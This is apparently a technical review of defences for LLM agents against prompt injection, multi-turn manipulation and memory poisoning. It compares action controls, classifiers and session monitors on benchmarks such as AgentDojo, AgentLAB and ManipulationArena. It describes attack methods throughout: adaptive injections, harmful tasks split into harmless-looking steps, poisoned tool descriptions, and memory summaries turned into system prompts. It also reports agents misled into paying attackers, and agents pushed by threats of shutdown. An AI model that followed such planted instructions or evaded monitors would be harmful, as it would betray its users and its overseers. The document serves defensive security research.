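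*ToolFence* (2026) found that CaMeL is also much slower than defences that only mark or filter text, because a task can require writing a program, rewriting it after errors and calling the quarantined model several times.

Progent appears to reduce utility less on AgentDojo, where the five models tested by Ma and colleagues lost between 4 and 11 points. That advantage disappeared on AgentDyn, a benchmark of more open-ended tasks in coding, shopping and everyday life. With Progent, the share of tasks completed fell from 46.7% to 6.7% for GPT-4o-mini and from 36.7% to 1.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. A list that a model writes in advance is likely to omit something when the user's request leaves much of the work open. A developer should therefore measure utility on the agent's own tasks before choosing a design, because a good result on AgentDojo may not carry over.

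### Attackers who adapt to the rules

Narisetty and colleagues warn that most of the evidence for action controls comes from tests with fixed attacks, which are not adapted to the defence. Model-level defences also looked strong in similar tests, but adaptive attacks later beat nearly all of them. Progent's designers had already tried three adaptive attacks on the model that writes the permissions, and the attack success rate rose only slightly. Two studies from 2026 provide independent assessments.

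Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, which both acted as the agent and wrote the permissions. They used eight user tasks from each of three AgentDojo workplaces, allowed one attempt per case and averaged three runs. For their adaptive attack, they wrote a text by hand to persuade the permission-writing model to allow the harmful call.

| Workplace | Attack success, no defence | Progent, fixed attack | Progent, adaptive attack | Utility under attack, no defence | Utility under fixed attack, Progent |
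|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Banking | 19.0% | 1.9% | 3.7% | 31.9% | 31.9% |
| Slack | 58.3% | 10.8% | 4.2% | 47.5% | 20.8% |
| Workspace | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 56.3% | 28.5% |
| Average | 25.8% | 4.2% | 2.6% | 45.2% | 27.1% |

The adaptive attack did worse than the fixed one, perhaps because wording that looked harmless to the permission writer was also less likely to influence the agent. Narisetty and colleagues call it a weak attack and say their result doesn't show that Progent would withstand a stronger one. They work for LaunchSafe, a company that builds such security tools, so they stand to gain from a favourable result, but they report Progent's drawbacks prominently. The defended agent made about 15 times as many model calls per task, and its utility fell by 18 points.

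The workspace row lowers the average attack rates because the small model didn't follow the planted instructions there even without a defence. Over banking and Slack alone, the rate fell from about 39% to 6% with the fixed attack and 4% with the adaptive one. Much of the lost utility may come from using a small model to write the permissions, since Progent reduced utility far less on AgentDojo when GPT-4o wrote them.

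AutoDojo, by Ma and colleagues, tests more defences (ten) against a somewhat stronger attacker. A language model writes an injection and revises it over six rounds. It receives only the number of times the injection succeeded, and isn't told which defence is in place. The results below are for GPT-4o-mini on 389 AgentDojo cases from banking, Slack and travel. The last column gives the share of user tasks completed without an attack.

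| Type of defence | Defence | Fixed attack | Adaptive attack, six rounds | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 58.6% | 52.4% | 66.7% |
| Prompting | Reminder | 39.3% | 40.4% | 68.4% |
| Prompting | Spotlighting | 51.7% | 46.8% | 59.6% |
| Filtering | PromptGuard | 54.2% | 49.4% | 63.2% |
| Filtering | DataFilter | 12.6% | 33.4% | 64.9% |
| Filtering | PIGuard | 0.0% | 28.0% | 43.9% |
| Filtering | ProtectAI | 7.2% | 15.4% | 47.4% |
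| Action control | Progent | 8.2% | 7.7% | 63.2% |
| Action control | DRIFT | 2.6% | 6.4% | 49.1% |
| Action control | ROPE | 6.4% | 4.4% | 59.6% |
| Action control | CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% | 26.3% |

Ma and colleagues highlight five defences that had held up against the fixed attack: DataFilter, PIGuard, ProtectAI, DRIFT and Progent. The adaptive attack did better than the fixed one against all of them except Progent. Their full results show that it also did no better than the fixed one against CaMeL or ROPE. ROPE blocks a sensitive call if an important argument came from untrusted content. Four of AutoDojo's six authors also helped design ROPE, so an outside test would be useful.

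Some adaptive rates are lower than the fixed ones because Ma and colleagues required a newly written attack each time. A real attacker could use whichever works better, so the higher rate is the better estimate. By that measure, every action control kept attack success to about 8% or less, while the best filter let through 15%. Against Progent on other models, the adaptive attack succeeded more often than the fixed one on three of the five, but never in more than 8% of cases.

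The adaptive attack more than doubled the success rate against DRIFT, which did worse in this respect than the other action controls. DRIFT uses a language model during the task to judge whether text conflicts with the user's request, so an attacker can try to word an injection to get past that model. CaMeL and ROPE base their decisions on where the data came from, which rewording an injection doesn't change.

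AttriGuard (He et al.) is designed to lose less utility by letting a model take part in the decision. Before each tool call, it reruns the agent's step with outside text rewritten to weaken any commands while preserving the information. If the agent no longer proposes roughly the same call, the software blocks it. In the paper's tests, no fixed attacks succeeded, utility fell by about 3%, and the agent used twice the usual number of tokens. An adaptive attacker who knew the defence and had a large budget still succeeded in 6.6% of cases with Gemini 2.5. AttriGuard could suit an agent that can't do its job under CaMeL's restrictions, but it offers no guarantee.

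These results favour action controls over filters, especially against an attacker who can make only a few attempts. They are much weaker evidence about a persistent attacker, because six rounds is far fewer than the 320 attempts per scenario that Google DeepMind's team of attacking agents made, and the adaptive tests by Nasr and colleagues didn't include designs like these. An attacker who knows the rules may also look for harm that they allow instead of trying to break them.

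Action controls also help when the model already resists most attacks. Shi and colleagues found that fixed attacks succeeded in 6.8% of cases against an undefended agent running on Claude Sonnet 4, and in 0.5% when Progent was added.

### Harm that the rules allow

These designs work best when the user's request determines the action, and have trouble when untrusted content has to determine it. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by how much the user leaves open. Some requests give every detail, such as a new address to enter. Others name the action but leave a detail to a file, such as "pay this bill". The most open requests leave the action itself unspecified, such as asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list. With no defence, fixed attacks on GPT-4o-mini succeeded in 43% of cases in the first group, 64% in the second and 88% in the third.

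Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the rate at or below 11% in all three groups, though the third contained only 24 cases. For many of those open tasks, Progent and DRIFT allowed only read-only tools, so an agent that followed the rules could not have done what the list asked. FIDES's yes-or-no questions offer a partial solution when the possible actions are known in advance, but Costa and colleagues left that feature out of their AgentDojo tests. If a user delegates everything to a list that strangers can edit, an attacker only has to add an item. AttriGuard, by He and colleagues, is not meant to stop such cases. Narisetty and colleagues consider tasks that must act on untrusted content to be the deepest open problem for action controls.

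An agent can do harm with a permitted tool even when the user has requested the action. In one of Ma and colleagues' examples, the user asks the agent to pay a December bill, but an attacker has changed the payment details in language that reads like an ordinary invoice. Even with PIGuard filtering the text, the agent pays the attacker and reports that it has settled the bill. A permission list that allowed payments to any account would not stop this either. A provenance check could block the payment because the account number came from the file, but the same rule would also block genuine bills. The check therefore needs another trusted source, such as a list of approved suppliers.

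Provenance checks rely on correct labels. If a user pastes a stranger's text into a request, the system treats that text as trusted. Mail servers can often authenticate an email's sender, but a genuine address doesn't show whether text the sender has forwarded is safe. Costa and colleagues use an email's sender and recipients to determine who may read it, and they acknowledge that someone may have shared it more widely. Narisetty and colleagues add that in the deployed form of FIDES, data counts as trusted if a developer forgets to label it. Treating unlabelled data as untrusted would be safer, but it would block more work.

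*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees depend on correct and complete rules, and that people make mistakes when writing them by hand. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their AgentDyn tests because it needs detailed rules for each new set of tools. An earlier study had found that CaMeL completed none of the AgentDyn tasks.

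Designers also tend to trust the descriptions of an agent's tools. In *Think Twice Before You Act*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in the descriptions of about 40% of the tools in each AgentDojo workplace. They chose rarely used, harmless-looking tools and tried to make the agent misuse more powerful ones, such as the tool for sending money. Progent and DRIFT stopped some of these attacks, but success rates remained relatively high. The attack works even if the agent never calls the altered tools, because the model reads every tool's description when it plans. A company that connects its agent to outside tool servers should review the tool descriptions and check them again when they change.

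Messages between agents raise the same issue. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* examines how instructions planted in a database can pass from one agent to another. If the second agent takes the first agent's message as a request from its user, its planner will treat the planted text as trusted, so the provenance labels have to be sent with the message.

Some attacks need no tool call. In another example from Costa and colleagues, the user asks for a summary of three emails, one of which contains an instruction for the quarantined model to produce an empty summary. FIDES delivers the empty summary to the right person without breaking any rule. False bank details in a summary would get through in the same way. Preventing misleading text is also outside CaMeL's stated goals. The few attacks that succeeded against CaMeL in Ma and colleagues' tests were all in the travel workplace, possibly because two of the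 attacker's goals there are to get the agent to prefer another legitimate hotel. Shi and colleagues left those two goals out of their Progent tests.

Information can also leak through what the agent chooses to do. Suppose an assistant reads a confidential file and invites an outside lawyer to a meeting only if a merger is going ahead. The invitation includes nothing from the file, but the lawyer can infer from it that the merger is going ahead. FIDES controls direct copying but does not prevent this kind of leak. Costa and colleagues explain that full protection would mean forbidding almost every action that outsiders can see after the agent has read something secret. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers demonstrated two such leaks in their own system, one of which used an error triggered by the attacker. Each leak may reveal only a little, but an attacker who can repeat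 it could learn more.

### Asking a person

When a task has to rely on untrusted content, the usual safeguard is to ask the user for approval. Human approval is an additional control that can fail in its own ways, and it doesn't make up for giving the agent excessive permissions.

The agent should need a person's approval for actions that are hard to undo and whose details the user hasn't already settled. These include paying a new account, sending private data to an unfamiliar address, permanently deleting files and expanding the agent's permissions in the middle of a task. Inviting Priya to a meeting doesn't need approval if Priya is in the user's address book and the user can easily cancel the meeting. A fixed rule handles routine cases like this more consistently than a person does, and it doesn't use up anyone's attention.

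A user asked to approve an action should see the exact tool call, including the recipient, the amount and any data that will leave, along with where the important values came from. Most users would probably approve a request that said only "Pay the December bill?", even if an attacker had changed the account number. They would have a reason to stop if the request showed that the number came from the file and differed from the account paid in November. Ordinary software should generate the request from the tool call and its provenance records. He et al. warn against relying on the agent to explain its own actions, because a compromised model can invent a convincing justification.

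Approving an expansion of the agent's permissions is harder than approving a payment. In Progent's main example, a user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice. The email asks for a summary of recent mail to be posted to the user's own Slack account, so the agent needs permission to read mail and send Slack messages. A few steps later, the agent reads another email containing a planted instruction to add permission to forward the inbox to a stranger. Both requests come from emails the agent has read. The user can tell them apart only if the approval message identifies which email prompted the request and who would receive the data.

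Costa et al. and Narisetty et al. both warn of approval fatigue, in which people who get too many requests start approving them without reading them. The concern is reasonable, since someone who has approved hundreds of harmless requests has little reason to expect the next one to be different. But neither group measured how often this happens or how many requests it takes.

Shi and colleagues compared two imaginary users on AgentDojo's fixed attacks, and didn't test real users either. Attacks succeeded 1.0% of the time when the user approved everything, and never when the user carefully reviewed the first list of permissions and every expansion. Real people presumably fall somewhere in between. The more useful finding is that the automatic rules alone cut the rate from 39.9% to 1.0%, leaving few attacks for the user to stop.

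Progent also needed few approvals, because only 6% of its permission changes were expansions. That figure probably understates the burden in ordinary use. In the three AgentDojo workplaces that Ma and colleagues classified, only four of the 57 user tasks left the choice of action to outside content. An assistant that works through to-do lists would ask for new permissions more often. Before deployment, a developer should count the requests that real users would receive in a normal week, and run a trial that includes some harmful requests to see how many people approve them.

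An attacker can also try to deceive the person who approves the agent's actions. For example, the attacker might plant an invoice saying that the supplier has changed banks, so that the new account number doesn't surprise the user when the agent asks for approval. The user should confirm such a change through a channel the attacker doesn't control, such as by calling a number already on file. Even a careful person can miss an attack in which each step looks reasonable on its own, and so can any rule that checks each tool call in isolation.

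## Spotting manipulation that is spread over many steps

Suppose the meeting assistant reads a confidential merger plan and then emails a progress report to an outside lawyer, which may include details of the plan. If the assistant had sent the email before reading the plan, the email could not have leaked those details. A rule applied to one tool call at a time would allow both calls in either order, because reading files and sending mail are part of the assistant's job. A defence needs a record of what the agent has already done to tell the two sessions apart.

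The provenance labels in CaMeL and FIDES are one such record, but they aren't designed for a user who gradually talks the agent into something it should refuse. They also work poorly when outside text is supposed to influence the agent, as product pages do for a shopping agent.

The three main forms of slow-burn manipulation within a session are pressure over a conversation, chains of harmless-looking actions, and gradual changes to the agent's goal. The choice of defence depends partly on whether the attacker is the user or a third party. A monitor can compare a third party's instructions with what the user asked for, but if the user is malicious, the original request is part of the attack.

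### Pressure over a conversation

In the main studies of conversational pressure, the attacker is the user. For *Helpful to a Fault* (2026), Talokar, Tarun and colleagues built STING, an automated attacker made up of four models. The first invents a harmless-looking character for the user and divides a harmful task into stages. The second plays the character and requests one stage at a time. The third checks each reply for refusals, the fourth checks whether the stage is complete, and their comments shape the next message.

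*How attackers persuade AI agents to break the rules*, an article from EPFL, the Swiss university where several of the researchers work, reports that the test used 176 scenarios, made up of 44 harmful tasks each worded in four ways. STING could try up to ten plans per scenario, with up to ten turns per plan. The scores below show how much of the harmful task the agent carried out, from 0 to 100, so they aren't attack success rates.

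| Model | Single request | STING, up to 5 plans | STING, up to 10 plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | 35.1 | 67.8 | 72.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 31.2 | 57.2 | 61.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 45.9 | 47.6 | 50.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 24.3 | 29.7 | 34.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 16.0 | 28.0 | 32.3 |

The score roughly doubled for three of the five models. For Gemini 3 Flash, the increase was small enough to be due to chance. Talokar and colleagues kept the best score from all the plans in each scenario but tried the single request only once, so the increase reflects repeated attempts as well as gradual persuasion.

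They also measured how soon the attacks succeed. Let D(s) be the share of scenarios in which at least one of the first s plans has worked. Their measure adds these shares together:

D(1) + D(2) + … + D(10)

Two agents can both fail in 60% of scenarios by the tenth plan but differ in how early they fail. The sum of the cumulative failure rates after each plan is 10 × 0.6 = 6 if all the failures come on the first plan, but only 0.6 if they all come on the tenth. An operator who suspends accounts after a few suspicious conversations would be much safer with the agent that fails later.

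Filters that check each message did little to stop STING. In English-language tests on Qwen3-Next, with up to five plans, Meta's Prompt Guard 2 classifier reduced the harmful score by 3.8% and OpenAI's moderation service by 12.5%. A paragraph about safety in the agent's system prompt reduced it by 38.9%, but also lowered the score on legitimate tasks by 5.7%. One likely reason for the difference is that the filters checked for individually harmful messages, while the agent could consider the whole conversation. The safety paragraph is worth adding despite that loss, but most of the harmful score remained.

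*Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) tests how an agent responds to gradual pressure from a simulated employee. The agent can list, read and write files in a company workspace. The employee starts with harmless requests, then mentions a deadline or a manager's wishes, and eventually asks for a change that removes a safeguard. In one scenario, the agent explains a company's rules for releasing AI models and makes a legitimate correction to them before the employee asks it to drop the requirement for human approval. The attack counts as successful only if the file ends up in the unsafe state, whatever the agent writes in its reply.

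Of the 157 scenarios, 135 contain a risky request and 22 contain only legitimate ones. Across nine models and 1,403 scored results, attacks succeeded 44.4% of the time. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the lowest rate, at 20.5%, and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite the highest, at 92.9%. The models rejected only five of 1,020 legitimate requests, so the more resistant ones weren't just refusing everything. The software around the model also mattered. When GPT-5.3 ran inside OpenAI's Codex, attacks succeeded only 3.8% of the time, but the agent also carried out less of the legitimate work.

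Attacks succeeded most often when the risky request came between the third and tenth turns, and less often when it came first. This fits the idea that doing ordinary work first makes an agent more compliant. But the early and late groups contain different scenarios, so some of the difference may come from the requests themselves. Putting the same request at several points in the same conversation would be a better test.

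The pressure in these scenarios builds up over many turns, but the harm happens in a single file edit. A company can therefore prevent the harm without detecting the pressure, by using ordinary software that requires a second person to approve any change to the release rules. In a real case that EPFL describes, Meta admitted in June 2026 that attackers had used simple social engineering to get its AI support assistant to give them access to Instagram accounts. Here too, a fixed identity check before any change of access would not depend on how persuasive the user was.

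### Harmless actions in a harmful order

Chained actions are harder to stop with one rule because no single step has to be unusual. In AgentLAB, Jiang and colleagues tested chains requested by a malicious user alongside three other attacks that work within a session. A planning model designed each attack, and an attacking model revised it based on the agent's behaviour. The table gives the success rates and maximum number of turns for each attack.

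| Model | Persuasion by the user (7 turns) | Chained actions requested by the user (20 turns) | Injection spread over steps by a third party (5 turns) | Gradual change of goal by a third party (15 turns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 | 78.1% | 96.3% | 93.1% | 92.2% |
| Llama-3.1 | 53.3% | 90.4% | 86.6% | 67.4% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 94.1% | 79.9% | 79.2% |
| GPT-5.1 | 59.8% | 94.6% | 21.5% | 73.7% |
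| Gemini 3 Flash | 46.2% | 95.9% | 43.1% | 15.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 27.2% | 73.3% | 0.0% | 5.3% |

(The study prints an overall rate of 69.9% for GPT-5.1, but the model's five rates, including one for memory poisoning, average 60.2%.)

Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted every spread-out injection and most attempts at persuasion, but chained actions succeeded in 73.3% of cases. According to Jiang and colleagues, an agent can recognise and refuse a harmful task when a user tries to persuade it to do one, but a chain splits the task into tool calls that are each acceptable. The agent may therefore have nothing to refuse until the last step, if at all.

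A third party can also build a chain by planting text that links the user's task to the attacker's. If the user wants a calendar entry and the attacker wants an email sent, the text can first give the agent a reason to search the mailbox. Jiang and colleagues compared this approach with one of AgentDojo's fixed attacks, which makes the whole demand at once. Chaining raised the success rate from 2.1% to 21.5% on GPT-5.1, but only from 41.0% to 43.1% on Gemini 3 Flash. Neither attack succeeded on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

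That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of spreading the attack out, because the spread-out version was also adaptive, while the other was a familiar, fixed text. In separate tests on GPT-4o and Qwen-3, allowing more turns raised the success rate more than allowing more rewriting did, which is some evidence that the number of steps matters.

Jiang and colleagues conclude that defences designed for single-step attacks don't reliably stop longer ones, and their results support this when the user is malicious. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, chained actions still succeeded in 57.9% of cases when the system prompt contained a safety reminder, and in 46.7% when a classifier screened for harmful prompts.

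The conclusion is too broad for third-party attacks. A small classifier that scanned tool results for instructions cut the success rate of spread-out injection from 21.5% to 2.8% on GPT-5.1 and from 93.1% to 6.9% on Qwen-3. It also cut the success rate of gradual goal changes on GPT-5.1 from 73.7% to 7.8%. A third party has to attack through text that the agent reads, and a classifier can often recognise pieces of an attack as well as the whole.

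That protection may also prevent agents from completing many legitimate tasks, an effect that Jiang and colleagues' comparison of defences leaves out. Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents against Long-Horizon Threats via Shadow Memory*, tested a classifier that does the same job. With GPT-4o-mini as the agent, it reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed from 62.2% to 24.3%, and spread-out injection still succeeded in 35.7% of cases. A detector that blocks this much legitimate work isn't a practical defence, even if few attacks succeed against it.

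### Gradual changes to the agent's goal

An agent on a long task bases its later decisions on its earlier results. When it books a meeting, for example, it checks people's availability early on, then uses the result both to choose a time and to judge whether the booking meets the user's request. If an attacker corrupts that early result, every later step can look like progress while leading to the wrong outcome. An attacker can also change the standard the agent uses to judge its work, as when product descriptions steer a shopping agent towards a brand.

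*AgentDoG2* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, November 2026), a study from the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory, tested such attacks on recent models. Its benchmark, ManipulationArena, has 888 attack plans based on 30 long tasks, and the target agent makes about 23 tool calls on average. An attacking agent follows the target's progress and adapts its plan. The attacks include false standards for success, harmful goals split into ordinary steps, and obstacles that make an unauthorised shortcut look necessary.

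On average, the attacks succeeded 46.8% of the time against Claude Opus 5.5 in Claude Code and 54.2% against GPT-6.1 Sol in Codex. The two agents had different weaknesses. Obstacles worked in 66.7% of cases against Opus 5.5 and 38.3% against GPT-6.1 Sol. Threats of shutdown or replacement worked in 44.2% of cases against Opus 5.5 and 84.5% against GPT-6.1 Sol.

These rates are probably higher than a stranger could achieve. Liu and colleagues kept only plans from attacks validated in earlier runs, so the benchmark leaves out the failures. The attacker could also watch the target work, which someone who plants text on a web page usually can't do. Finally, the attacks came through six channels, including tool descriptions, outside content, the agent's memory and the user's own instructions. The averages combine attacks by users with attacks by third parties, so a defender can't use them to estimate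 how exposed an agent is to either one.

The same study reran AgentLAB on newer models, and attacks still succeeded in 26.0% of cases overall against Opus 5.5 and 35.8% against GPT-6.1 Sol. The original averages were 28.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and, after correction, 60.2% for GPT-5.1. This suggests that OpenAI's models have improved considerably, while the results for Anthropic's have changed little. The comparison is rough, because Opus models are larger than Sonnet models and the newer tests ran inside different software.

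The pressure may also come from another agent with a legitimate part in the task, such as a hotel's booking agent. The travel and property agents that Gomaa and colleagues tested often gave up private details in such conversations. This kind of pressure is harder to monitor than a planted web page because the user wants the two agents to exchange information. A question about the number of guests fits the request, and the next five questions may too, even if the answers together reveal much more than the booking requires. A list of details the agent may disclose, fixed before the conversation starts, gives the software a definite rule to enforce. Wang and colleagues tested their monitor only on single agents and left multi-agent systems to future work.

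### Adding up risk over a session

The simplest defence that takes account of the whole session is a running risk score. Sinha and Zaharia demonstrate one in Omnigent, Databricks' open-source software for controlling agents. Their example agent opens a checklist, reads two vendor documents and emails a summary to a group of reviewers. A third-party attacker has added a line to the checklist telling the agent to send a copy to an outside address.

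Each document the agent reads adds 30 to the score, and the software blocks sending once the score reaches 50. The agent has read two documents by the time it tries to send the summary, so the score is 60 and the software blocks the email.

The rule would also block the legitimate report, because even without the planted line, the agent reads the same two documents and reaches the same score of 60 before emailing the reviewers. The rule therefore stops the agent from doing its intended job. Sinha and Zaharia suggest that the software could ask a person for approval instead of blocking, but then every ordinary review would need approval, which risks approval fatigue.

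They also write that "no single-action rule could have caught this". A list of approved recipients would have caught it. The email tool is meant for sending reports to the review group, so a rule that allows only the group's addresses would stop the outside copy and let the normal report through. The two rules fail in different cases:

| What happens in the session | Score | Risk-score rule | Approved-recipient rule |
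|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads two documents and emails the reviewers | 60 | Blocks | Allows |
| Agent reads two documents and emails an outside address | 60 | Blocks | Blocks |
| Agent reads one confidential document and emails an outside address | 30 | Allows | Blocks |
| Agent reads two documents and emails an approved account that an attacker controls | 60 | Blocks | Allows |

As the third row shows, this score's main weakness is that it counts documents regardless of what they contain or where the data is going. One confidential contract can matter more than ten public brochures. A better version would add to the score only when the agent reads confidential material, and apply the limit only to recipients outside the approved list. Scores are most useful when a company can't list every recipient in advance, or when the danger depends on quantity, as with an agent that deletes many files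 or makes a series of small payments.

The software enforces the rule reliably. The agent has no tool for removing or changing a policy, and it can add one only with the user's approval. If two policies conflict, the one that blocks the action prevails. Planted text therefore can't make the agent switch off the protection, but an attacker who knows the threshold can try to stay below it.

### Checking each action against the original request

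A monitor that uses a language model can take account of meaning, which a score can't. But if it reads the whole session before each action, the amount it has to read grows quickly. In a session with 24 steps, it would read one step, then two, and so on, for a total of 24 × 25 ÷ 2 = 300 steps. It can also miss early warning signs in a long transcript.

Wang and colleagues' system, ShadowMem, keeps short notes instead. The notes record what the user wants, any suspicious facts, and any resemblance to known attack patterns. After step t − 1, the memory manager M combines the previous notes with what has just happened, s. A judge J then considers the next proposed action, a, in light of the updated notes, m:

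mₜ = M(mₜ₋₁, sₜ₋₁)

decisionₜ = J(aₜ, mₜ)

In one example, a malicious user asks the agent to find a strategy document, look up an outside contact and email the document to that person. The notes first record that the document is confidential, then that the contact works for a possible competitor. The judge allows the two searches and blocks the email.

One small model, Qwen3-4B, does both jobs. Wang and colleagues trained it to make correct decisions and to keep notes that would help with later ones. They then tested several versions against chained actions requested by a malicious user, with GPT-5.1 as the agent:

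| Monitor | Attack success rate | Legitimate tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Trained judge that reads the whole session | 16.7% | 77.8% |
| Untrained judge with notes | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Trained judge with notes | 8.3% | 94.4% |

The untrained version blocked every legitimate task, even when it used the larger GPT-5-mini. A company therefore can't get these results just by asking an untrained model to watch its agent. The test had only 18 legitimate tasks and at most 41 attacks, so one or two cases can move a rate by several percentage points. The training examples came from the same kind of attack as the test.

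The third-party tests covered banking and team messaging in AgentDojo. With no defence, injection spread over several steps succeeded in 93% to 98% of cases, depending on the agent's model. ShadowMem reduced the success rate to zero on all three models, while the share of legitimate tasks completed fell by less than three percentage points. Another defence, IPIGuard, kept the success rate below 4% but lowered task completion by up to eight points. Wang and colleagues split the test cases at random and trained on the same five kinds of attack they tested, so ShadowMem's result may not carry over to an unfamiliar attack.

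Removing the user's intent from the notes made attacks by third parties succeed more than ten times as often, raising the average rate from 0.7% to 7.5%. Removing the list of known attack patterns raised it only to 1.4%. When the user was malicious, removing the attack patterns had the larger effect, raising the success rate from 8.3% to 20.8%, compared with 12.5% when the user's intent was removed. The user's request is therefore a good reference point when the attacker is someone else, but when the user is the attacker, the monitor has to recognise the harm itself.

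Wang and colleagues then let the attacker adapt. A malicious user who knew how ShadowMem worked succeeded in 12.5% of cases. This rose to 25.0% when a strong coding agent rewrote the attack with access to the monitor's notes and its reasons for each refusal. In one successful attack, the user supplied an innocent background story that the monitor couldn't check. Third-party attacks still never succeeded, even with the same access, because the attacker couldn't alter the user's request. An operator should therefore hide the monitor's notes and reasons from users, and give no weight to a user's claim of permission unless other records confirm it.

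The monitor usually raised the alarm at or next to the harmful step, so it can often stop an action before it runs. But no test session had more than 24 turns, and Wang and colleagues didn't test gradual changes of goal. If the monitor updates its notes on what the user wants as it goes along, an attack that shifts the goal slightly on each of 200 pages could shift those notes too. Ordinary software could keep an exact copy of the original request that neither model can edit.

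### Models trained to judge whole sessions

Liu and colleagues trained two kinds of monitor. AgentDoG2 checks a completed session for unsafe actions, so it is suitable for audits. AgentDoG-Step checks each action before it runs, using the session so far.

Judging long sessions is still difficult, even for leading models. GPT-6.1 Sol correctly judged 94.9% of sessions in R-Judge, an older test where the agent makes about two tool calls on average. It correctly judged 62.7% in Liu and colleagues' new test, ATBench-Pro, where the average is 49. Length may not explain the whole drop, because the new test also covers subtler kinds of harm. On ATBench-Pro, the 4-billion-parameter version of AgentDoG2 reached 80.3% and the open-weight model GLM-5.3 reached 83.4%. The AgentDoG2 models had an advantage because the same system generated their training sessions and the test, though from separate source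 material.

Llama Guard 3, an older classifier for harmful chat messages, scored 59.9% accuracy on ATBench-Pro but correctly flagged none of the unsafe sessions. About 60% of the sessions were safe, so a monitor that approves everything would score about the same. Anyone choosing a monitor needs to know its detection rate and false alarm rate separately, because accuracy can hide a total failure to detect attacks.

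AgentDoG-Step did better on individual actions. Across three tests, its 4-billion-parameter version correctly classified at least 87.9% of the safe steps and of the unsafe ones. To measure the effect on attacks, Liu and colleagues started with an agent running on the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B. They improved the rules in its surrounding software and retrained the model on corrected versions of its failures, then added the monitor.

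| Agent | Attack success rate, AgentLAB | Attack success rate, ManipulationArena | Accuracy on ordinary tool use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 35.1% | 65.8% | 75.3% |
| New rules and retraining | 28.7% | 28.0% | 66.7% |
| New rules, retraining and step monitor | 22.1% | 21.4% | 67.4% |

Most of the improvement on ManipulationArena came before the monitor was added, and the monitor then stopped roughly another quarter of the successful attacks in both tests. Gains were larger on ManipulationArena than on AgentLAB, possibly because the same method produced both ManipulationArena and the training attacks, though the scenarios differed. The full defence lowered accuracy on ordinary tool use by about eight percentage points, although Liu and colleagues describe it as preserving utility. A second round of rule changes and retraining made little difference on AgentLAB and slightly worsened the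 result on ManipulationArena.

A monitor that checks every step can interrupt many legitimate tasks even if it rarely blocks a safe action by mistake. If it wrongly blocks 1% of safe actions and its mistakes are independent, a session with 23 safe actions has about a 21% chance (1 − 0.99²³) of at least one false alarm.

### Why most alarms would be false

Session monitors, like classifiers that scan incoming text, produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a company runs a million sessions, attackers target 100 of them, and the monitor gives one verdict per session. If it detects 95% of the attacked sessions and wrongly flags 1% of the others, it raises 95 true alarms and 9,999 false ones.

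| | Sessions | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacked | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Not attacked | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |

The company gets 10,094 alerts, of which 95 are real, or fewer than one in 100. A person spending five minutes on each alert would need about 840 hours to review them all.

In a benchmark with 400 unsafe sessions and 600 safe ones, close to the mix in ATBench-Pro, the same monitor would raise 380 true alarms and six false ones, so more than 98% of its alerts would be correct. A defender therefore has to measure false alarms on the agent's own legitimate sessions and estimate how common attacks are. Nobody has good figures for attack frequency, but the company can repeat the calculation with several guesses.

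Improving detection from 95% to 100% would add only five true alerts in this example. Cutting the false alarm rate from 1% to 0.01% would leave about 100 false alerts, and about half of all alerts would then be real. No monitor described here has shown a false alarm rate that low on long sessions.

Having the monitor check fewer sessions is more practical. Suppose that only 20,000 of the million sessions involve both private data and an attempt to send something to an unapproved recipient, and that all 100 attacks are among them. If the monitor checks only those sessions and its error rates stay the same, it produces 95 true alerts and 199 false ones, so nearly one alert in three is real. Ordinary software can select these sessions from their tool calls, without a model judging anyone's intentions.

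The software could also respond to an alert with something milder than ending the session, such as switching the agent to writing drafts or holding outgoing messages until the user has seen the recipient and the contents. A false alarm then only briefly delays a legitimate user, and a third-party attacker can't get messages out without the user seeing them. If the user is the attacker, someone else has to review the held messages. The software should also stop the agent from saving anything during a flagged session, because a monitor that starts afresh each session may miss an attack that resumes from the agent's memory.

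## Keeping an agent's memory from carrying an attack forward

In one example of memory poisoning, a stranger's email leads the meeting assistant to save a note that the user wants a certain outside address on every invitation. The assistant does nothing harmful that day, so a session monitor may find nothing to block. Three weeks later, the user asks for a meeting about the merger, and the assistant recalls the note and includes the outside address on the invitation. The second session contains no hostile email, and the assistant appears to be following its user's wishes.

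### How an agent stores and recalls information

A language model keeps nothing between sessions, so the software around it has to save text and add it to the model's input later. Unit 42's *When AI Remembers Too Much*, published in October 2025, describes how Amazon's Bedrock Agents service does this. When a session ends, a model summarises the user's goals and the agent's actions. The software stores the summary for up to 365 days and adds it to the agent's instructions in later sessions. Text from a web page can therefore get into the summary and return as part of the system prompt, which has more authority than the tool output it first arrived in.

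Unit 42 built a travel assistant on this service and had it read a web page containing hidden instructions. The assistant's replies looked normal because the instructions targeted the summary rather than the conversation. In later sessions, the assistant sent the user's conversation history to an outside server. Amazon responded that its optional Guardrails filter gives effective protection. Unit 42 had left that filter off, so the demonstration doesn't test that claim.

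Other products divide the work differently. In ChatGPT, the model decides what to save and calls a memory tool. Mem0, an open-source system, uses a separate memory manager that reads the conversation and extracts facts. To recall memories, the software may give the model every saved entry, search for entries similar in meaning to the user's request, or use a second model to pick the relevant ones.

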